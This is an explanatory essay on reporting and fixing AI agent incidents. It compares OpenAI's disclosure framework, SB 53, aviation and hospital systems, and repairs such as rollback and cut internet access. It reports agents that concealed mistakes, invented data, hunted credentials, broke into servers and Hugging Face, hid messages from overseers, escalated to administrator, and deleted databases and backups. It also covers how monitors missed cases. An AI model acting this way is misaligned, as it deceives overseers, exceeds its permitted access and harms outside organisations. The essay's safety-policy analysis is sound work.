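On 16 September 2026, after the wiki incident became public, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misalignment, meaning behaviour in which a model pursues something its developer or user did not intend. It covers training, evaluation and deployment, and nobody needs to have suffered any harm. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe how it works:

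1. Any employee can flag a suspected case.
2. Safety and alignment teams review it and choose one of three tracks.
3. OpenAI aims to publish a case that is ready for disclosure within six business days, and one that needs a minor investigation within twelve.
4. Cases that need a larger investigation take longer, though OpenAI may publish a first notice before it has finished.
5. An employee who thinks the reviewers were wrong to withhold a case can take it to senior leaders.

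The company published six reports the same day:

- An unreleased model in the Astra family wrote instructions to itself to ignore its developer's messages, and to feel "no obligation to be subservient" to the user. OpenAI found 27 such notes.
- During training, GPT-5.6 Sol left itself notes about concealing mistakes and inventing missing data.
- A model looked for exposed credentials on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, while searching for earnings figures. When it couldn't get the figures, it made them up.
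- Models that needed a source to cite uploaded their own files to public websites and cited those, or did so to run an image search. This happened in October 2025 and again in January 2026.
- Models in separate training runs passed messages through Artifactory, OpenAI's internal software server. Outsiders already knew much of this from the Hugging Face investigation.
- Agents working together uploaded a workbook to public websites so that the others could fetch it, although their instructions allowed only local files.

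These reports are useful, especially to other developers. No law required any of them, and a company interested only in its reputation would probably not have volunteered the first. But the earliest incident was already eleven months old when it was disclosed, which shows how late disclosure can be under the old practices.

The weakness is that OpenAI decides what to report. It has said it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators, which suggests that the current ones leave much to judgement. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, notes that OpenAI can still conceal cases because the framework is voluntary. Employees can appeal to senior leaders, but in the wiki case employees had accused executives of pressing them to keep quiet.

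The six-day and twelve-day targets also apply to the wrong cases. OpenAI expects complex incidents involving third parties to go on the slowest track, which has no stated number of days. A note that a model wrote to itself might therefore reach the public within six business days, while an organisation whose server an agent has entered waits for the end of a longer inquiry. Private messages to victims need a separate deadline, even when there is good reason to delay publication. For example, Services Australia confirmed a weakness in its Medicare portal only the day before OpenAI released the six reports, and publishing the details then would have helped attackers.

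### How aviation protects people who report

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by asking pilots to report their mistakes. Many were reluctant to confess to the body that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System now receives about 100,000 reports a year, mostly about events in which nobody was hurt.

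Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and climbs to the wrong altitude. The pilot sends NASA a report. Analysts there read it, remove the names, and send back a dated slip as proof of filing. They warn the FAA or the airlines if the problem looks urgent, and add the anonymous version to a public database. If the FAA learns about the climb in some other way, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the licence if:

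- the pilot filed the report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it;
- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the pilot was unfit to fly;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

This immunity is narrow. It waives the penalty but not the finding that a rule was broken, and it excludes deliberate violations. It also encourages prompt reporting, because reports must be filed within ten days. A similar rule could protect AI developers that promptly report a near miss, such as the notes that OpenAI's agents began leaving each other in May, but not those whose agents had already broken into someone else's system. Under a ten-day limit, OpenAI's email to Services Australia would have been 19 days late.

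Two features of aviation reporting, immunity and anonymity, won't carry over easily to AI. Pilots mainly fear losing their licences, so a promise to protect those is enough to get them to report incidents. An AI company also fears bad publicity, lawsuits and its competitors, and immunity from a regulator's fines wouldn't protect it from these. Anonymity is harder too, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, and a description of the incident may be enough to identify the company. Individual engineers may be easier to protect than their employers. SB 53 partly does this by forbidding frontier developers to punish certain employees who warn the authorities of a catastrophic danger.

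### How medicine protects candid analysis

American hospitals face a different threat, which is that a frank account of what went wrong with a patient could become the best evidence in that patient's lawsuit. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 addresses this through *legal privilege*. A hospital prepares its analysis of an event for a *patient safety organisation*, a federally listed body that collects such analyses from many hospitals. With few exceptions, this privilege stops anyone from obtaining the analysis for use in a lawsuit or disciplinary case. Anyone who discloses it improperly can be fined.

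The privilege doesn't cover the patient's medical record, or information the hospital keeps separately for some other purpose. The patient can still find out what dose the nurse gave, but the staff's later discussion of the reasons stays private.

The boundary is hard to enforce. Florida's constitution gives patients a right to see records of adverse medical incidents, and the family of Marie Charles sued a hospital there after she suffered a severe neurological injury. The hospital withheld some of its incident reports because it had placed them in its patient safety system. In 2017 the Florida Supreme Court ruled for the family, holding that the federal law did not protect records that state law already required the hospital to keep. Without that ruling, a hospital might have been able to withhold ordinary records by placing them in its patient safety system.

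There is less evidence that the privilege makes patients safer. In 2019 the US health department's Inspector General found that 59% of acute-care hospitals in the Medicare programme worked with a patient safety organisation, and that nearly all of those found it valuable. This is a good sign that hospitals trust the arrangement, but they can value its legal protection without learning much from it. The national database meant to combine the reports published its first figures only in 2019, fourteen years after the law passed.

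The line between facts and analysis would be easier to draw for agents than in a hospital, because software records most of the facts. If the dental clinic sued the hosting firm, it should be able to obtain the employee's request, the command log, the agent's permissions and its chain of thought. The firm could withhold a memo in which its engineers discussed whether they should have given the agent permission to delete. They would be more likely to write that memo if they knew the clinic's lawyers couldn't read it out in court.

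### What secrecy costs

California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. According to the text on CounselStack, a legal database, officials may send the reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The list does not include the organisation that the agent harmed, so a developer could comply fully with the law without that organisation learning anything about the incident.

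A victim needs some facts quickly, such as how the agent got in and which files or passwords it took. The agents in the Hugging Face breach were not identified as OpenAI's until four days after Hugging Face announced it. None of the rules in the table requires a developer to tell the victim that the developer's agent was responsible, or to warn other companies that use the same agent and might want to change a setting immediately.

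The harm to the public takes longer to appear. Without published cases, outsiders can't tell whether incidents are becoming more common, whether one developer has more than another, or whether officials act on the reports they receive. Surgeons choosing a stapler had a similar problem when most reports of misfires went into a database that only the FDA could see.

California tries to compensate with an annual summary for the legislature, which must leave out identifying details. The first is due on 1 January 2027 under Section 22757.13 of the state's Business and Professions Code. It will contain no incidents if none in 2026 met the reporting threshold, even though agents from several developers broke into other organisations' systems that year.

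Some secrecy is justified, because a full report may describe a weakness that nobody has fixed. The secrecy should end when the weakness is fixed, and it should not apply to the victim. California could keep the original report confidential, require the developer to notify the victim directly, and publish a short account after the fix.

### Designs for a better system

Researchers had been designing reporting systems for AI before the 2026 incidents. Dixon and Frase, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, proposed a mix of mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. The mix makes sense because each source misses something. A developer is unlikely to volunteer its worst failure, so the law should require that report. No law can list every useful near miss in advance, so companies also need somewhere to report the others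 voluntarily. Citizens should be able to report too, because the clinic's receptionist may know that something has gone wrong before any company does. Dixon and Frase also wanted an independent agency to investigate incidents, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for American plane crashes.

SB 53 combines mandatory and voluntary reporting on a small scale. Developers must report critical safety incidents and may also report those involving less powerful models. Members of the public can use the same reporting channel, but only for critical safety incidents. Officials must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

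*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* is less a proposal than a way of comparing systems. It sets out seven choices that anyone designing a system has to make, then draws lessons from nine case studies of reporting in safety-critical industries. The seven choices show how different the systems described above are:

| Choice | California's SB 53 | Aviation Safety Reporting System | OpenAI's framework |
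|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Warn the state of serious danger | Learn from mistakes | Tell the public about misalignment |
| Who reports, and to whom | Developers and the public, to an emergency agency | Pilots, controllers and other aviation staff, to NASA | Employees, to OpenAI's own teams, which publish |
| Type of incident | Catastrophic harm, loss of control, weight theft, deception | Almost any safety problem | Unintended behaviour by a model |
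| How far the risk has become harm | Usually death, injury or mass damage | Mostly near misses and hazards | No harm needed |
| Enforcement | Fines of up to $1 million | None; limited immunity instead | None |
| Anonymity | The state knows the developer; the public does not | NASA removes names | None for the company |
| What happens next | Official review and a yearly summary | Alerts and a public database | Publication, on a timetable OpenAI sets |

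These choices depend on each other. A system meant to punish people needs names and a precise reporting threshold, while one meant for learning works better with a loose threshold and no names. If a single agency tries to do both, people may send it only what they must. The study therefore distinguishes systems run by regulators from those run by other government agencies, and the second arrangement won over the pilots.

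The third design responds directly to the Hugging Face case. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026 by Zaheed Kara, makes seven recommendations:

1. Require reports of near misses.
2. Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to establish whose agent was responsible.
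5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Test safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly.
7. Make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The public learned of the recent incidents from developers, victims, outside researchers and government evaluators rather than through a reporting law. GovAI takes this as evidence that the laws have important gaps, and that conclusion is hard to dispute.

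Extending reporting to tests and internal use would change more in Europe than in California, because the EU has a research exemption, while California's SB 53 already covers internal use and excludes only evaluations designed to produce the deception in question. The Hugging Face incident fell outside California's system because it did not meet the harm threshold. The first recommendation therefore matters more in California than the second.

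A developer could make an agent's owner easier to identify by adding a recognisable signature to its agents' internet traffic, though agents that fake their own logs might learn to remove it. Adding the signature in the network equipment, where the agent can't reach it, would be safer. Neither method would identify an open-weight model running on a private computer.

Data preservation looks like the cheapest of the seven, and several others depend on it. An independent investigator can do little if the developer deleted the logs after 30 days. But preserving data conflicts with privacy, especially for customers who chose a service that stores nothing. A reasonable compromise would be to require developers to keep complete records of their own training and testing, which need not involve customer data, and to make them preserve customers' records only once somebody has noticed a problem.

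The safe harbour needs the most care. If it protected a company from all penalties, the company could break a rule, report it and carry on. GovAI sensibly suggests a pilot. Aviation's limits would be a good starting point. They set a short deadline for reporting and exclude deliberate violations and cases where somebody has been harmed.

### Near misses and the people who read them

United's narrow escape shows why near misses are worth reporting. TWA's pilots needed to know about the misleading approach before anyone died, but most reporting laws would have applied only after 92 people had been killed.

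Somebody still has to read the reports. In OpenAI's simulation of Astra's coding work, the monitor raised a serious flag on about one task in 1,600. If a law treated every such flag as a near miss, a developer whose agents carried out ten million similar tasks a month would file about 75,000 reports a year. At 15 minutes each, reading them would occupy about ten full-time staff. A government could afford that, but the staff would spend most of their time on minor errors, such as an agent deleting the wrong temporary file, and might overlook a report of an agent that had found a way onto the internet.

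Heavy penalties and short deadlines make this worse, because companies report anything doubtful to be safe. In 2018, the EU's data protection law introduced a 72-hour deadline for reporting data breaches, and Britain's regulator was soon taking about 500 calls a week. In roughly a third of them, the caller decided after talking to staff that there was nothing to report.

The receiving agency also needs people who can understand the reports. California's Office of Emergency Services mostly deals with wildfires, earthquakes and floods. An official there who doesn't know how AI agents work could act on a report of 50 deaths, but would make little sense of a report that agents are leaving each other notes on a software server.

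A narrower duty would avoid most of the burden. Developers could report a near miss individually only if an agent had got around an access control or an explicit instruction, and the same fault could plausibly affect people outside the company. They would report other near misses as monthly counts. The notes on Artifactory would have gone into the counts until late May, when staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The case would then have needed its own report. Companies would still have to judge which faults could plausibly affect outsiders, and some would judge in their own favor, so an auditor should occasionally compare the counts with the logs.

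The deadline matters as much as the definition. If the duty to report had applied to what OpenAI's on-call staff found on 27 June, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face. The 72-hour deadline that New York and Illinois will set would have fallen on 30 June, eleven days before the agents got in. The official reading the report would still have had to recognise why a message board between agents was dangerous, which OpenAI's own leaders had not yet done.

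## What counts as fixing a fault in an agent's behaviour?

An incident report can warn people about an agent, but it doesn't stop the agent from repeating the behaviour. A fix may block the agent's access to certain files, or it may only reduce how often the agent deletes the wrong ones.

### Patches and recalls

A software patch replaces faulty code. The vendor can test the patch against the exact input that caused the fault, but the patch protects only customers who install it. In March 2017 the makers of Apache Struts, a tool for building websites, patched a serious flaw. Equifax, an American credit agency, left a copy unpatched, and in May attackers used the flaw to begin stealing the records of about 147 million people. The developer of a hosted model avoids this problem because it can change the model for every customer at once, but customers often can't refuse a change that makes their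 agents worse.

Under American rules, a *recall* of a medical device can be a removal, in which the maker takes the device back, or a correction, in which the maker repairs, adjusts or relabels it where it is. A recalled heart monitor may therefore stay beside the bed with new software. The FDA also expects the maker to check whether customers received the recall notice and acted on it. For the most dangerous faults, that can mean contacting every customer.

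A repair can introduce new faults. In 2021 Philips recalled millions of breathing machines because the foam that muffled their noise could crumble, and patients could inhale the pieces. Philips put new foam in some of the ventilators, then had to recall some of those because the new foam could come loose and block the flow of air.

### From usage limits to shutdown

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written when most people used language models as chatbots, sets out what a developer could do if a released model turned out to be dangerous. The developer could block particular users, limit how often people used the model, remove features, ban certain uses, or shut the model down. This range of options was meant to avoid a choice between doing nothing and cutting everyone off. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a developer reduces the number of requests customers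 can make each hour but exempts approved customers such as emergency services.

Early chatbots were fairly easy to shut down. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before other businesses depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues expected shutdowns to become harder as companies built products on models. They wanted developers to arrange fallback systems in advance and to write contracts that let them restrict access.

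O'Brien and colleagues' list of corrections mentions limits on a model's tools and independence only briefly, though these are among the most useful corrections for agents. The list is also mainly for developers, but a hosting firm can take away its own agent's permission to delete without waiting for anyone. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a developer can't enforce most of these restrictions on an open-weight model that people run themselves.

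### Stronger and weaker repairs

American hospitals often rate a proposed fix as weak, intermediate or strong, using a ranking that the Department of Veterans Affairs developed and RCA2, a 2015 guide to root cause analysis, spread more widely. Weak actions, such as training, warnings, new policies and double checks, depend on people paying attention. Checklists and software improvements are intermediate. Strong actions change the equipment or the surroundings so that the mistake becomes difficult or impossible. For example, concentrated potassium chloride can stop a patient's heart if a nurse injects it undiluted, and keeping the bottles off the ward works better than putting a warning on them.

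Nobody has tested this ranking on agents, so the ratings below are a matter of judgement:

| Repair | Who can do it | How fast | What it leaves unsolved | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | Deployer, or the developer of a hosted model | Minutes | The damage so far; the fault returns when the agent does | Strong but temporary |
| Narrow its permissions | Deployer | Minutes, if someone knows every route | The same tendency wherever the agent still has access | Strong |
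| Change its instructions | Developer, product maker or deployer | Minutes to hours | The agent may not follow them | Weak |
| Add a monitor | Developer or deployer | Minutes if it exists, weeks if not | Missed cases and false alarms | Intermediate |
| Return to an earlier model | Developer; deployer, if the old version is still on offer | About a day | Faults the earlier model shares | Intermediate |
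| Retrain the model | Developer | Weeks or months | Rare failures, and any new faults | Intermediate |
| Withdraw the model | Developer | Hours to days | Customers who depend on it; copies elsewhere | Strong |

Requiring a person to approve each deletion would count as a double check, which is weaker than it sounds because an employee who has already approved forty harmless deletions that day will probably approve the next one too. Retraining is a weak action for hospital staff, but it should be rated higher for agents because its effects last and apply to every copy of the model. Even so, it usually makes a mistake less likely rather than impossible.

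The hosting firm whose agent deleted the dental clinic's database could replace the agent's delete command with one that moves files to a holding folder for 30 days. The agent would be just as likely to mistake the database for clutter, and moving it would still take the booking page offline, but an engineer could put the database back in a minute.

### Returning to an earlier GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. GPT-4o was mostly answering questions, not working as an agent, but the repair is unusually well documented.

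OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timetable for the update's release and withdrawal. The company finished releasing it on Friday 25 April, watched how people used it over the weekend, and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Staff changed the system prompt late that night, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

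It made sense to start with a quick, weak repair and follow it with a slower, stronger one. Restoring the previous version worked because the fault had arrived with the update. Going back to an earlier model might not have helped the hosting firm. In the firm's experiment, a different developer's model deleted the database almost as often, so the fault had little to do with any one version.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it, with good results, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. If OpenAI had adjusted the model and rerun the same tests, a pass would not have shown whether the flattery was gone. OpenAI has since said it would add tests for flattery.

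### OpenAI's shutdowns in July 2026

OpenAI's first repair before the Hugging Face break-in was narrow. On 5 and 6 July, after agents had taken over the Artifactory server, staff removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the vulnerable paths into the server and limited the requests agents could send. OpenAI records three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server on 6 July, so anyone checking the repair that day could reasonably have thought it had worked. But just after midnight on 8 July, agents got out through a different flaw, and that afternoon they built a new message board out of folder names.

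Taking away a login is a strong action, but it closed only the route that staff knew about, and the agents still had a reason to look for others. No model had ever solved 198 of the hacking test's 898 tasks, and those 198 included 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Removing the impossible tasks would have been a stronger repair than blocking another route.

The repairs after 19 July were much broader. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages, and blocked the hacking test from running. They later removed Artifactory from that research environment. By 23 July OpenAI had reported shutting down all work that used the experimental model's family and had locked away the models' weights. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the model behind most of the attack, and of models derived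 from it.

On 29 July staff found another, little-used version of the model, six days after OpenAI had supposedly shut down the whole family. Withdrawing the model was comparatively easy because only a few of OpenAI's own staff used it. Withdrawing GPT-5.6 Sol would also have stopped the agents of OpenAI's customers.

### Anthropic cuts off the internet

After Anthropic found that Claude had broken into real organisations during tests, it paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. Anthropic then built a monitor that can block an escape attempt before the command runs, end the task and alert a person. It also asked outside testers to isolate their test environments from the internet by default, check the isolation before each evaluation, and confirm that every task is solvable.

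The original instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, so when Claude did reach the internet, it sometimes concluded that the internet must be simulated. Under one of the new rules, testers should instead write "You should not access the internet", which still makes sense if the agent finds a connection.

In October Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions on real websites and cut live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026). Access will stay off until the company is confident it can control its agents (Сизов, *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, 2026). Anthropic also said that its alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as intended, was not yet sufficient for skills such as searching and using a computer.

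Cutting access is a very strong repair if Anthropic has closed every route, because it doesn't depend on the judgement of the model or a monitor. Anthropic tested several monitors on records of the break-ins. Although its new blocking monitor caught them reliably, one that reviewed the agents' reasoning afterwards missed the most worrying case because it accepted Claude's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

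The repair, cutting off internet access, covers only Anthropic's own evaluations, and customers' agents often need the internet to be useful. It also makes the evaluations less like real work, so Anthropic will find it harder to tell whether its agents have become safe enough to reconnect.

### Retraining

Restoring a model to an earlier point in training won't help for long if the training that caused the fault stays the same. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, which was still in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had apparently picked up the habit from tasks that mentioned one. Anthropic discarded three days of training, then changed the tasks before continuing.

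That took days because Anthropic caught the habit early. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system that ran them. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems such as being impossible or rewarding cheating, and put those tasks back only after fixing them. Some flawed tasks still stayed in use because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

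### A hundredfold reduction

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how often a model tried to compromise systems outside its assigned hacking task. The rate could be more than 100 times lower with a released product's system prompt and scaffolding than with the plainer set-up OpenAI uses to test research models. This is good evidence that instructions can do more for agents than the hospital ranking would suggest. Unlike a nurse, who may never read a memo, a model receives its instructions on every task.

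This doesn't show that the product is a hundred times safer. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and says only that the rate "can" fall this far, so the figure may be the best result rather than the typical one. It also doesn't give the starting rate. A fall from 20% to 0.2% would still leave 2,000 attempts in a million such tasks. OpenAI names ChatGPT's set-up in one part of its report and Codex's in another. The instructions and the scaffolding changed together, so outsiders can't tell which made the difference.

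The evaluation covers one harmful tendency in one kind of exercise. In the same month, GPT-5.6 Sol deleted customers' files while running in Codex, so a product's set-up can discourage hacking and still allow other accidents. The result also doesn't cover companies that connect to the model with their own software and write their own instructions.

### How many clean runs are enough?

Engineers usually want to see a fault happen before they repair it. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, they need roughly 3/*p* independent runs, where *p* is the chance that it happens on each run. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 runs therefore takes about 3,000 runs to reproduce. At ten minutes per run, that is 500 hours for one agent, or 10 hours for 50 copies running in parallel.

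If the engineers make a repair, run the task another 3,000 times and see no failures, they can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is no higher than about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, they would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 runs. An agent used a million times a day could therefore still fail about 1,000 times a day.

| Clean runs | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures a day at that rate, in a million uses |
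|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |

Even a single failure in testing raises the upper limit on the true failure rate. In the clinic's case, restoring the missing file dates cut deletions from 11 in 2,000 runs to 1 in 2,000. The true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 420, so the firm should also narrow the agent's permissions.

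These figures also assume that the runs are independent, and repeated tests often aren't. Suppose a fault always appears on one kind of task, which makes up 2% of the agent's real work, and never on any other. If an engineer chooses 30 tasks at random from that work and runs each one 100 times, there is about a 55% chance that none of the 30 is of that kind and all 3,000 runs are clean. Running 3,000 different tasks once each would be a better test.

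Engineers can save time by starting a run just before the mistake. Anthropic replayed records of its break-ins up to the point where Claude was about to do something harmful, then let different models take the next step. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, compared with about 85% for Mythos 5.1 and 100% for Opus 5. When a model misbehaves as often as Mythos 5 did, engineers need far fewer runs to measure the fault. However, the method doesn't measure how often a model would reach that point on its own. In another case, Opus 5 held back less often than the model originally involved.

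### Why tests may not resemble use

Anthropic also simulated the hacking exercise to see whether its newer models had the same faults. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models did much better, but it would be hard to call either one fixed.

These rates may be higher than those in ordinary use. In every run where a model did serious harm, it had correctly described at least part of its surroundings as fake, and models seem more willing to do harm when they believe nobody real will suffer. The software that ran the exercise was also meant to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic doesn't know how often customers give Claude an impossible task or leave it unclear what it may touch.

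Tests can also make a model look safer than it is, either because the model recognises them and behaves better than usual or because they leave out the conditions that matter. Before the break-ins, Anthropic had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution. The agents involved had worked for 10 to 34 hours per run, so a test that lasted a few minutes might have ended long before the trouble began.

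A company can test the agent under more realistic conditions on a copy of its own server, with the same files and permissions. A developer can also release a repaired model to a small share of its customers first. If the new version handles 1% of a million daily uses, it will reach 3,000 uses in about seven hours, all on real tasks. Some of those customers may encounter another failure, so they should have backups and permissions that limit the damage.

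### Putting things back

Repairing the agent doesn't help people who have already lost something. If the hosting firm restores the clinic's database from the previous night's backup, the bookings patients made that morning will still be missing. The clinic might be able to rebuild them from confirmation emails. The backup also has to be somewhere the agent can't reach, since the agent that deleted PocketOS's database also deleted its backups.

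Before an agent tries to undo its own mistake, a person should at least check its plan and any claim that the data is gone for good. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make things worse by building on it. Replit's agent claimed that data was gone for good, but its user then recovered it.

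Restoring a backup can't undo some kinds of harm. If an agent has read a password, the owner needs to change it, and if the agent has sent an abusive email, somebody needs to apologise. Agents may also leave things behind that other agents can use. On 19 July 2026, agents running on a different OpenAI model found secret keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage, and used them to make themselves administrators again.

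The developer also has to look for victims who haven't noticed anything. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 test runs missed some runs that had internet access. When staff found those runs in August, they discovered a fourth break-in, which had happened in January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, found no other cases as serious, and says it has notified everyone affected.

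### Telling other deployers and checking later

The hosting firm can protect its own customers by changing a permission, but other firms may be running the same model and scaffolding with the old settings. The developer should tell them directly. OpenAI explained the GPT-5.6 deletions through an employee's post, which many of its customers probably never saw. When another company has built the product, that company would have to pass the warning on, because the developer may not know who its customers are.

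Developers could also borrow the check the FDA expects after a recall. In the clinic's case, the company that sells the scaffolding could count how many customers have installed the version that restores the file dates, then call the rest. It should start with those whose agents are allowed to delete files.

A deployer also needs to keep watching after the repair. If the old fault appeared once in 1,000 tasks and the hosting firm's agents carry out 200 tasks a day, the firm needs 15 days, or 3,000 tasks, without a failure before it has reasonable evidence of any improvement. A developer whose model carries out a million tasks a day reaches 3,000 in under five minutes, but they count as evidence only if its monitoring would detect a failure. Both have to start counting again when the developer changes the model, because the earlier tasks tested the old one.
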